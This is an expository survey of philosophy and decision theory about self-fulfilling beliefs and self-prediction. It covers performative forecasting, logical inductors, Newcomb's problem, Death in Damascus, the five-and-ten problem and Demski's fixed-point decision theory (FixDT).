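Economists met this problem in public forecasting. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, begins the history of the problem with Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Grunberg and Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that a public forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct.

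Suppose, for example, that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each percentage point by which a forecast puts her above 50% moves half a point of the vote to her opponent. If a pollster announces 60%, she gets 55%. If he announces 55%, she gets 57.5%. But if he announces about 56.7%, she gets about 56.7%, so the forecast is accurate.

To find that number, the pollster has to know how voters react. The proofs from 1954 show only that a correct forecast exists. Perdomo shows that a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can still learn to make calibrated forecasts, which match the outcomes on average. For example, events forecast at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. A stronger version of calibration also requires a match within groups, such as smokers over 60.

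Perdomo's method starts from existing algorithms that use the outcome of each forecast to adjust the next one, so that past errors tend to cancel out. These algorithms work even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also work when the outcome merely reacts to the forecast. After n rounds, the forecaster has used n forecasting rules, and the method picks one of them at random for each new case. With a good algorithm, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The method applies when forecasts can influence outcomes but not the facts on which the forecasts are based, such as a patient's age.

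Nearly all earlier results of this kind required the outcome to respond continuously to the forecast. Perdomo's doesn't, and this matters in practice. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to the student.

When there is no fixed point, a forecaster can compensate by choosing between forecasts at random. In an example of Perdomo's, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it. The chances are then about 0.51 and 0.49, so the forecasts and the chances both average about 0.5. The errors cancel out in any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

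These forecasts are calibrated but not useful. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst that any forecast can get in this example. A forecaster who always announced 0 would bring the chance down to 0.01 and have an expected squared error of 0.01, and one who always announced 1 would do equally well. Perdomo describes calibrated forecasts as stable, because no rival would score better on the outcomes that the calibrated forecasts produce. An optimal forecast scores best when we judge each forecast on the outcomes it would itself produce. The difference between stable and optimal forecasts is close to Konek and Levinstein's distinction between judging a state of belief and judging the act of adopting it.

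Perdomo argues that a good forecaster should use a forecast's influence. But in this example, accuracy alone doesn't determine which way the forecast should influence the event. If the event were a heart attack, announcing 0 and announcing 1 would be equally accurate, but the patient would care which was announced.

### Prices near the threshold

Random choice helps only in a limited way in Caie's case. Suppose a woman faces a new version of A every day and tosses a coin to choose between credences of 0.499 and 0.5. The proposition is true on about half the days, and her credence averages about 0.5, so she is calibrated overall. But on each day, her credence is still off by about 0.5.

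Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method in 2016 that gives similar results without any coin tosses. Their procedure, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them day by day. Each probability is like the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The only requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

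For each day, take the sentence "Today's price for this sentence is below 1/2." If the prices stayed near 0.4, every such sentence would be true, and a trader could keep buying tickets for 0.4 and collecting 1 on each. If they stayed near 0.6, every such sentence would be false, and a trader could keep selling tickets for 0.6 and never pay out. The prices must therefore approach 1/2.

A trader who bought whenever the price was below 1/2 and sold whenever it wasn't would still make a fortune. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this strategy by requiring trades to vary continuously with prices, so that no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at the threshold. This lets them use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable prices exist. They compare the result to a person whose friend, who has a brain scanner, asks her about the claim "Your credence in this claim will be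 below 80% tomorrow morning." Her credence would end up so close to 80% that she couldn't tell whether the scanner would show it to be below 80%.

Egan and Elga's argument leaves room for this kind of imperfect self-knowledge. Such self-knowledge allows the prices to be very nearly coherent, but it doesn't make them accurate, because each day's sentence is either true or false and a price near 1/2 is far from both 1 and 0.

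### How many beliefs are like this?

Handstands that depend on exact credences are rare, but in *Against the Truth Norm* Carr argues that philosophers can't set such cases aside, because a great many ordinary beliefs are partly about what the believer herself believes. Whether a woman is secretive, for instance, depends on which beliefs she keeps to herself.

Carr criticizes the rule that people ought to believe all truths and nothing else. One problem comes from what Sorensen called blindspots. "There is a spider in my shoe, and I don't believe there is" may be true of someone, but it stops being true once she believes it. So if she had to believe every truth about the world as it is, she would have to form a false belief.

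An alternative rule, that people ought to believe what they would believe if they were omniscient, can require false beliefs. An omniscient woman would know how to cure cancer, so she would truly believe either that she was going to publish a cure or that she was letting people die needlessly by keeping quiet. The rule therefore implies that a real woman, who knows no cure, ought to believe one of these things about herself, though both are false.

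We also can't require an agent to be omniscient while everything else stays the same. Carr gives three claims that can be true together: certain numbers will win tomorrow, a woman would buy a ticket with those numbers today if she believed they would win, and she won't buy a ticket today. If she believed the first claim, she would buy a ticket, making the third false. None of the three is mainly about her beliefs, so a rule that covered only beliefs about other things would have no clear boundary.

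A weaker rule, that people ought to have no false beliefs, fits Conee's advice to Galileo. But someone could follow it by withholding judgement about everything. Carr concludes that true beliefs may be valuable even though there is no general duty to have them.

This is a strong objection to measuring everyone's beliefs against omniscience, but it doesn't show that ordinary beliefs are often self-defeating. The woman can correctly believe that she won't buy a lottery ticket, and holding that belief won't make her buy one. The belief would become false only if she also knew which numbers would win.

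## Can an agent assign probabilities to a choice it is still making?

A woman who never plays the lottery can correctly believe that she won't buy a ticket today. But if she is standing at the counter, deciding whether to buy one, the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think she shouldn't assign a probability to either choice, although the shopkeeper watching her may. Levi described this as deliberation crowding out prediction. On a weaker version of the thesis, she can't be certain of either choice while she is still deciding, but she may still assign probabilities to them.

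The weak version is plausible, because if she is certain that she will leave without a ticket, it is hard to see what she is still deciding. The strong version is more surprising, because she is unsure what she will do, and credences are supposed to measure uncertainty.

### Betting on one's own choice

*Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977) briefly gives one argument for the strong version, which relies on the connection between credences and bets. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain should pay up to 25p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. This connection fails when the bet is on a person's own act. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and the difference is worth £2 to her. Someone offers her a £1 ticket that pays £4 if she orders white. She will buy it and order white, because she gains £3 and gives up only £2. She would do the same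 if the ticket cost £101 and paid £104. Buying either ticket shows only that she wants the £3, whereas buying tickets on the weather on the same terms would show a credence of at least 1/4 in the first case and at least 101/104, or about 0.97, in the second.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a similar bet to show what would follow if she did have such a credence. Suppose the ticket pays £1 if she orders red, which she prefers anyway. She should be willing to pay any price up to £1 for it, since she can order red and get her money back. If her credence is the rate at which she will bet, she is certain that she will order red. By the weak version of the thesis, white is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so nobody would ever have an option worse than her best one, and rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule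 out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has betting credences about her options.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that someone can be willing to buy the ticket and order red without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. If the diner has any doubt that she will order red, she may not want to risk nearly £1 for a gain of almost nothing. Levi answers that if ordering red is up to her, she can't have this doubt about buying the ticket and ordering red together, and that if she can only wait to see what she orders, she isn't deliberating.

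This seems right about the bet, but the bet may not measure what she believed before anyone offered it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the assumption that credences are betting rates, because a bet can affect the thing it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he could win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because worrying about it would keep him awake. The diner's tickets affect her order even more directly, because they pay her to choose one wine or the other.

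### Are these probabilities idle?

Spohn's other argument, which doesn't involve betting, is that a theory of the diner's choice has no use for the probability that she will order a given wine. To choose, she needs to know how much she would like each wine, but not how likely she is to order it. She will order the one she likes best, however likely that was, so nobody could work out the probability from her choices or preferences.

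Hájek replies that people can have attitudes that play no part in a decision. He quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with our preferences about things we can't affect. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may wish for sunshine, even if the wish makes no difference to what she should do.

Credences about one's own acts are also hard to separate from other credences. In one of Hájek's examples, a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. In another example, someone is deciding between two job offers when the dean at one university adds $10,000 to the salary. It would be natural for her to think she is now more likely to take that job, even though she is still undecided.

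Hájek also answers Levi's worry that the rules of choice would have no use. A person may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to work out which choice is rational. Until she does, several options remain possible as far as she knows.

The philosopher Huw Price defends the thesis differently. He thinks that a deliberating person has, from her own point of view, no evidence about what she will do. Hájek objects that she can remember her past choices and may notice a slight inclination towards red that nobody else can detect. Joyce (2007) goes further in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, arguing that her beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. She is therefore free to believe what she wants about those acts, a freedom much like the one Velleman claims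 for intentions.

A credence she can set as she likes is very different from the shopkeeper's prediction, and this difference may be much of what defenders of the thesis had in mind. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the disagreement is often about words. The thesis holds if credences are dispositions to bet, as in the British philosopher Frank Ramsey's model, but it fails in a trivial extension of that model.

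Prediction and decision can be distinct even if both give a person a view of her future. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He predicts that he will go, but he hasn't decided to. If he had decided, his view of the future would rest on his reasons for walking, not on evidence that he was likely to walk. This is a good reason to distinguish prediction from decision, but it doesn't show that someone who is still deciding has no use for a probability.

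### Newcomb's problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if he expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if he expects her to take the second box as well. The second box always contains $1,000.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the probability of the million being there is 0.9 given that she takes one box, and 0.1 given that she takes both. Evidential decision theorists use these conditional probabilities to calculate what each choice is worth:

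One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theorists conclude that the agent should take one box. Causal decision theorists use the probability m that the $1,000,000 is already in that box, because her choice can't affect whether it is there. Taking one box is then worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so they conclude that she should take both.

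The value of m depends on what she expects to do. If her credence that she will take one box is h, then

m = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h.

With h at 0.3, for example, m is 0.34. The calculation also works backwards, so anyone with a credence of 0.34 in the million is committed to a credence of 0.3 in taking one box. Spohn noticed in his 1977 paper that this holds for any event whose probability differs between one's options. He concluded that a decision maker can't have an unconditional probability for such an event. Levi further concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, isn't a proper decision problem.

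A causal theorist needn't worry about this here, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of m. So far, the probability she assigns to her own choice seems to make no difference to what she should do.

Spohn now thinks that even a causal theorist should take one box. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, compares the problem to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which a scientist pays $10,000 to anyone who intends at midnight to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin causes only a few hours of sickness. Someone firmly resolved before midnight to drink it gets the money, and then drinks it because of that resolve. Spohn suggests that the player's decision may likewise cause both the prediction and her taking one box. This requires her to be committed to one box before she has heard of the problem. Spohn admits that this sounds strange, but points out that people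 often discover while deliberating that they had already made up their minds.

### Death in Damascus

In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a causal theorist needs to know what he expects himself to do. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the man will be in and will wait there, so the man will survive only if the prediction is wrong.

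Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does. For the man in Damascus, the relevant hypotheses are that Death is waiting in Aleppo and that Death is waiting in Damascus.

Suppose Death's predictions are 90% reliable, and let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is waiting there is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. The man would survive in Aleppo if Death were in Damascus, and in Damascus if Death were in Aleppo, so his chances are

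Aleppo: 0.9 − 0.8a

Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8a.

If he is sure that he will stay in Damascus, a is 0, and Aleppo looks safer by 0.9 to 0.1. If he is sure that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer by the same margin. The two cities look equally safe only when a is 0.5. On the causal theory, he therefore needs a credence about his own choice, because without a value for a, he has no probability for where Death is and can't tell which city is better.

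Now suppose he dislikes the journey so much that he would accept a loss of 0.1 in his chance of survival to avoid it. Going to Aleppo is then worth 0.8 − 0.8a, and the balance moves to the point where

0.8 − 0.8a = 0.1 + 0.8a,

which is a = 0.4375, or about 0.44. An evidential theorist gets a simpler answer. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is evidence that Death is there, and his conditional chance of survival is 0.1. The cost of the journey therefore settles the matter, and he should stay in Damascus.

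If the man ignores the cost and always heads for the city that looks safer, he is sure to go to Aleppo when a is below 1/2 and sure to stay when it is above. This is the same jump that left Caie's example without a fixed point. But in Caie's example a credence of exactly 1/2 made the proposition false, whereas here it makes the man indifferent, so he might do either. If he then goes to Aleppo with a chance of 1/2, his credence matches the chance it produces.

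At that credence, he thinks Death is as likely to be in one city as the other, so each seems to offer him an even chance of survival. Yet he still puts his probability of dying at 0.9, because he thinks the prediction is 90% likely to be right whatever he does. The 0.5 is his estimate of how safe each city is before he takes his own going there as evidence. Whether he should act on that number is the same question that divides causal and evidential theorists over the boxes.

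Whichever city Death announced as the prediction, the man could go to the other one and make it wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random.

### Choices an agent can stand by

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, tried to deal with such cases by asking whether a person would still want an option after deciding on it. An option is ratifiable if it has at least as high an expected value as any other, supposing the person has finally decided on it. Rabinowicz (1985) examines and questions Jeffrey's ratifiability rule.

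This calculation treats the decision and the act as separate, since a player who has decided on one box might still grab both at the last moment. Suppose the predictor's forecast depends only on her decision. If she has decided on one box, the million is there with a probability of 0.9 whether or not she then grabs both, so grabbing both would gain her $1,000 and deciding on one box isn't ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, the probability is 0.1 whichever she then takes, and taking both is again better by $1,000. Taking both is therefore the only ratifiable option, and an evidential theorist who follows Jeffrey's rule will give the same answer as a causal theorist.

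Neither option is ratifiable for the man in Damascus, because once he has decided on either city, the other looks safer. The rule explains what is wrong with each decision but doesn't give him an alternative.

Hájek describes a procedure that the American philosopher Brian Skyrms offered in place of this single test. A person starts with credences about what she will do and uses them to calculate what each option is worth. She then raises her credence in any option worth more than the average she currently expects, and calculates again. She repeats this until her credences stop changing.

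Suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 in going to Aleppo and ignores the cost of the journey. He then has a 0.74 chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 0.26 chance in Damascus. If he raises his credence by a quarter of the difference, it becomes 0.32. Repeating the calculation takes it to about 0.39, then 0.44, and it approaches 0.5. If he instead became certain each time of going to whichever city looked better, his credence would switch between 0 and 1 forever.

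Frank Arntzenius uses a similar procedure but allows it to end without certainty. On his account, the man reaches a mixed decision, which means that he ends rational deliberation with a credence of 0.5 in each act. Greaves's deliberational version of epistemic decision theory applies the same idea to choices among credences. Skyrms also uses the idea to connect decision theory with game theory. The man and Death resemble two players in a game where one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, and a player in such a game often does best to be unpredictable.

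These procedures contradict the claim that deliberation excludes credences about one's own acts, because deliberating here is largely a matter of revising such credences. They also suggest why these credences differ from an observer's forecast. The man revises his credences by asking what he would have reason to do if they were correct, not by studying his past behaviour. In this respect, his credences resemble intentions, on the view that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning.

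A credence of 0.5 still doesn't settle which city the man goes to. He thinks both are equally good, so he can pick one or toss a coin, but as soon as he is on the road to Aleppo he will wish he had stayed. With the cost of the journey included, his final credence is accurate only if his chance of going to Aleppo is about 0.44. Since he is indifferent at that point, his preferences don't give him that chance rather than another. The procedure finds a self-prediction he has no reason to revise, but it doesn't explain how he comes to act as predicted.

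### When evidential and causal advice agree

Deliberation might also remove the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. Let d be the difference between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both. On the evidential theory, taking one box is better than taking both by

$1,000,000 × d − $1,000.

In Huttegger's example, d starts at 0.8, and the player should take one box. If it fell below 0.001, she should take both.

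Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that d falls to zero as she deliberates. The predictor presumably works from something that affects her choice through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no more information about the box. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle", a more sophisticated version of a twinge from which she could learn directly what the predictor had done.

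Skyrms modelled the process and found that the player can get stuck before becoming certain of her choice. He assumed that d gets close to zero only as she becomes nearly certain what she will do. If she starts out undecided, d is large, and she leans towards taking one box. As she becomes more certain that she will, d shrinks to 0.001, and the two options look equally good. If she became any more certain, taking both would look better and she would move back, so she stays almost certain that she will take one box.

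Huttegger objects that a player has no reason to stop examining herself just because two options look equally good. As long as her choice seems to carry information about the box, she may have more to learn. He therefore lets d keep shrinking as she deliberates, whatever her current credence. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but once d is small enough she starts to favour taking both, and she ends up certain that she will. Under these conditions, evidential and causal theorists give her the same advice.

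The agreement depends on how much she can learn about herself. If she thinks the predictor knows something about her choices that she can't discover by reflection, d may stay above 0.001, and on the evidential theory she should still take one box. With these prizes, even a difference of one percentage point that she couldn't explain would be enough. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", because she believes that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. He accepts that this belief needn't be irrational.

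David Lewis objected to the earlier argument on the grounds that decision theory should also advise people who don't know themselves well. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that an ordinary person may find either hard to follow. But imperfect self-knowledge is common. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein note that nobody can feel the difference between credences of 0.523924357 and 0.523924358. They also describe Jane, whose credence in rain is 1/2 but who thinks there is only a 50% chance that her credence is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her credence isn't 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. By her estimate, the bet gains her 50 cents on average, but she is certain to lose $1 because her credence is in fact 1/2.

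### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reasons about its own code can go wrong by proving too much about what it will do. Suppose the program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the rules of the problem, and it searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it finds a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten, it takes the five. If the search ends without one, it takes the ten.

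Let S be the sentence "If the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0." Suppose the program finds a proof of S. It then takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is vacuously true, because in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever the part after "if" is false, and the program doesn't take the ten. Proving S therefore leads the program to take the worse bill, and the second half of S is true only because of that choice.

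This would be harmless if there were no proof of S to find. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems that can express enough arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. The program's system can prove that conditional as follows:

1. If S is provable, the program finds the proof and takes the five.
2. If the program takes the five, S is true.
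3. So if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, S is provable, and the program takes the five. The first step assumes that the search runs long enough to find the proof, but versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length allow the same result in a real search.

S is like the belief that it will rain in Canberra, since each would be true if the believer accepted it. But the program can't choose whether to accept S, because its system proves S whenever it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true."

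One remedy is to make the program do whatever it proves it won't do. Before comparing the bills, it looks for a proof that it won't take the ten, and takes the ten if it finds one. It does the same for the five. The rules of the problem imply that taking the ten yields $10, so from S the system could prove that the program doesn't take the ten. The program would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove S. This enforces something like the weak version of Levi's thesis, since it stops the program from ruling out an option before choosing. But it also means the program must do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't, and the search must be long enough to find the relevant proofs.

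Another remedy is to use probabilities instead of proofs. To find the probability of an outcome given that the program takes the ten, the usual formula divides by the probability that it takes the ten. If the program is certain that it will take the five, that probability is zero and the formula is undefined. The program can avoid this by choosing at random once in every hundred decisions, say, so that neither choice has a probability of zero. But taking the ten at random may have different consequences from taking it deliberately, especially if a predictor treats the two cases differently.

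A causal theorist instead imagines changing the program's choice while leaving everything before it the same. This gives the right answer for the two bills, but it is harder to apply when a predictor has run a copy of the program. The copy's output follows from the same code, so it isn't clear whether we should imagine changing that output too.

In the forum discussion of *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a commenter says that he can know what a chess program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move. The post's writer replies that if the commenter knew every logical consequence of the program's code, supposing a different move would lead to a contradiction, from which anything follows. On this view, an agent has to be uncertain about something to compare its options. The post also suggests that many self-predictions could each come true, and that the agent's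 real decision is which one to adopt. Demski's decision theory FixDT takes a similar approach.

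## Which belief should an agent adopt when several would each come true?

Whatever credence Bob adopts at the edge of the chasm would match his chance of getting across, so he can't choose between credences by their accuracy. But he would much rather get across than fall, and he would succeed if he were certain of succeeding, so it seems sensible for him to become certain.

Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, turns this idea into a general decision theory. Scott Garrabrant chose the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski credits the ideas mainly to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, then to himself and several others.

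### Beliefs as maps

Decision theorists usually start with an agent that already has a probability for every proposition. Bob would then be stuck with whatever credence he happened to start with. In FixDT, the agent starts instead with a function b. For each probability assignment p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is the assignment it thinks would be correct if it adopted p. So b is the agent's opinion about a response function, extended to all its propositions at once.

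The agent then adopts one assignment, p, that meets two constraints. The epistemic constraint is that p must be a fixed point, meaning that b(p) = p. The instrumental constraint is that p must have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points.

An ordinary prior is a constant map, like the flat response function for rain, so it has only one fixed point. An agent that wants a picnic can't expect sunshine for that reason. Its wishes can affect which belief it adopts only when there are several fixed points.

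Demski also requires b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. Some real response functions jump, but b represents the agent's opinion, not the true response, so he defends continuity as a limit on how precisely an agent knows itself.

An agent that isn't sure which map is right can take a weighted average of several. Suppose one map sets the probability that a parcel arrives today to 1/5 and otherwise changes as little as possible. Another map only rules out exactly one of that parcel and the neighbour's arriving, because both are on the same van. At every fixed point of the average, there is a 1/5 probability that both parcels arrive and a 4/5 probability that neither does. The weights don't affect this result, because they matter only when the maps conflict.

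### Raising an arm by expecting it to rise

So far the agent has to decide both what to believe and what to do. Demski removes the second decision by connecting the agent's motors directly to its beliefs about them.

Suppose a robot has a credence p that its arm will go up, and the arm goes up with a chance of

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This curve is S-shaped. A credence of 0.1 gives a chance of about 0.03, and a credence of 0.9 gives about 0.97. To find the fixed points, we set b(p) equal to p and rearrange:

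p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0.

The solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot assigns a utility of 10 to the arm going up and 0 to it staying down, these credences have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The robot adopts a credence of 1, and the arm goes up.

The robot never consulted a list of possible actions. On this theory, an action is something in the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. Demski says his fingers react to what he expects them to type, much as troops react to where a general expects them to go. *agents as webs of beliefs*, a 2026 forum post, notes that Garrabrant's logical inductors form beliefs but aren't agents, then takes up the suggestion under the heading "Actions are beliefs".

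This resembles active inference, in which the brain signals that the arm is already up while it is still hanging down. But the robot's belief is never false, because the robot only predicts that its arm will go up, and the arm then goes up.

Now suppose someone installs the motor backwards, so that the chance of the arm's going up is 1 − b(p). The fixed points are the solutions of

(2p − 1)(p² − p − 1) = 0,

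and the only one between 0 and 1 is 1/2. The robot must therefore accept an expected utility of 5. A credence of 0 would raise the arm every time, but the robot would then be certain of something false. An engineer who could send the motor commands would have no such trouble, since she could just send the opposite command.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Suppose the motor is the right way round and the robot's credence that the arm will go up is 0.6. The chance of the arm going up is then about 0.65. If the robot changes its credence to match, the chance rises to about 0.72, and further corrections take it to about 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. If the robot started from 0.4, its credence would approach 0 in the same way. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attracting, because corrections from nearby lead towards them. The one at 1/2 is repelling. A credence of exactly 1/2 would be right, but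 at 0.51 the chance is 0.515, so correcting the credence moves it further from 1/2.

This matters because the robot has to learn how its motor works, and it can observe only whether the arm goes up, not the chance that it will. Demski imagines it learning roughly as a logical inductor does, with hypotheses that gain weight when they push its credences towards what then happens. Near an attracting fixed point, hypotheses that push towards it tend to gain weight. For instance, at a credence of 0.9 the arm goes up about 97% of the time, which favours any hypothesis that was pushing the credence up. Near a repelling fixed point, hypotheses that push towards it tend to lose weight.

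An attracting fixed point can be bad and a repelling one good. Suppose a motor raises a robot's arm with chance 1/2 + (2p − 1)³/2, where p is the robot's credence that the arm will go up. The fixed points are again 0, 1/2 and 1, but now only 1/2 is attracting. If the robot is certain its arm will go up, it is right. But if its credence slips to 0.9, the chance is only about 0.76. If the robot corrects its credence to match, the chance falls to 0.57, and after another correction it is almost 1/2.

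An engineer might try to build a motor that is easier to learn. Demski considers one that shifts the robot's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them, so that only the best actions are fixed points. But this motor has to compute which outcomes are better, so we might as well have it choose the best action given the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory.

### Finding out what one controls

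Even an attracting fixed point can go undiscovered. Demski describes an agent that divides its confidence between the true map and a false one, which moves every credence halfway towards a bad fixed point. For our robot, the bad fixed point is 0, so the false map turns p into p/2. With equal weights, the average of the two maps is

(3p² − 2p³)/2 + p/4,

and its only fixed point is 0. The robot adopts that credence and its arm stays down. Both maps predicted this, so neither gains any weight, and the robot never learns that it could have raised its arm.

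The robot would have learned the true map if it had started with more confidence in it. The average of the two maps has another fixed point only if the true map has at least 80% of the weight. If the true map has 90%, the robot can adopt a credence of about 0.94 that the arm will go up. The arm then goes up about 99% of the time, while the false map gives this a 47% chance, so the false map quickly loses weight.

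Demski compares this to a problem with futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using betting markets. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If the government rejects the policy because of these bets, nobody finds out how it would have gone, and the bettor gets their money back.

A commenter on the post doubts that this problem is unique to FixDT. The commenter argues that some absurd ritual might create utopia at once, but we'll never find out because nobody has a good reason to try it. The commenter also thinks an agent could find repelling fixed points by exploring. If its beliefs move outwards everywhere around some region, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent could get closer to it by reversing its usual corrections.

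Demski replies that exploration can't confirm a fixed point the agent didn't already believe in, unless the agent tries credences that break the epistemic constraint. He adds that a hypothesis that held the agent at a repelling point would not reliably profit and would eventually go broke. The reader answers that if the agent adopts a true fixed point, any map that gives a different chance there will predict badly and lose weight.

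That answer seems right, but it doesn't help the robot with equal weights. At a credence of 0.9, the true map gives the arm a 97% chance of going up and the false one gives it 45%, so a few trials at that credence would be good evidence for the true map. The epistemic constraint rules out those trials because 0.9 isn't a fixed point on the robot's present beliefs.

Another commenter on *FixDT* sketches a case in which learning does work. An agent watches two systems, A and B, each of which can be in one of two positions, say up or down. It knows that it controls one of them and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. The system it controls goes up with a chance of

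f(x) = 1/2 + ∛(2x − 1)/2,

where x is the agent's credence that it will. This curve is very steep in the middle, and its attracting fixed points are 0 and 1.

If the agent's credence that it controls A is w, then x must satisfy

x = w f(x) + (1 − w)/2.

One solution is always 1/2, and the highest is x = (1 + w^(3/2))/2, which is about 0.68 when w is 1/2. So an agent that wants both systems to go up can start with a credence of 0.68 that each will. The system it controls will go up about 85% of the time, and the other system will go up half the time. As evidence accumulates that the agent controls A, its credence that A will go up can rise towards 1, while its credence that B will go up falls to 1/2.

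The commenter notes that this fails if 0 and 1 are repelling fixed points. For example, with the motor 1/2 + (2x − 1)³/2, an agent that has any doubt about which system it controls has only one fixed point, 1/2.

The sketch also depends on how steep the motor's curve is. With the motor 3x² − 2x³, the agent has a choice of beliefs about a system only if it is more than two-thirds confident that it controls that system. If it starts with equal confidence in both hypotheses, it must adopt 1/2 for both systems. Both hypotheses then predict two fair coins, so the agent learns nothing, even though 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points of the motor. So besides attracting fixed points, the agent needs initial uncertainty that leaves it room to experiment.

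### When a whole population learns

In an economy, many people's beliefs can together determine an outcome that none of them controls. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a large population that repeatedly forecasts whether a public event will happen, such as an influential journalist writing an optimistic column. The chance of an optimistic column equals the population's average credence that there will be one.

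This is Leap on a large scale, since any average credence produces a matching chance. If people live forever and give all past columns equal weight, they soon agree. In simulations with half a million people, almost all disagreement disappears after 75 rounds. But the number they agree on differs between simulations, because it partly depends on chance events. Bouchaud and Farmer compare the process to a Pólya urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls settles at a value that nobody can predict beforehand.

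Their main model adds deaths and forgetting. Each week, a person's new credence is

(1 − λ) × old credence + λ × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for an optimistic column and 0 otherwise, and λ is small. A few people die each week, and newcomers with random credences replace them. People now go on disagreeing forever.

In an appendix, the chance is instead an S-shaped function of the average credence. If the curve is steep enough, the average has an attracting fixed point on each side of 1/2 and a repelling one between them. It stays near one attracting point for a long time, then suddenly switches to the other. This can happen when an unlikely run of columns pushes the average past the repelling point, after which ordinary learning moves it to the other attracting point.

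The typical wait between switches grows like (1/λ)e^(Γ/λ), where Γ depends on the shape of the curve. If we set Γ to 0.1 and treat the formula as exact, the wait is about 140 years when λ is 0.02 but over 40,000 years when λ is 0.01. Someone who couldn't measure λ very precisely couldn't predict when the next reversal would come. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, calls these reversals "crises" and stresses that belief only appears to converge. He offers this and similar models as plausible scenarios, but concedes that there is no decisive evidence that real economies work this way.

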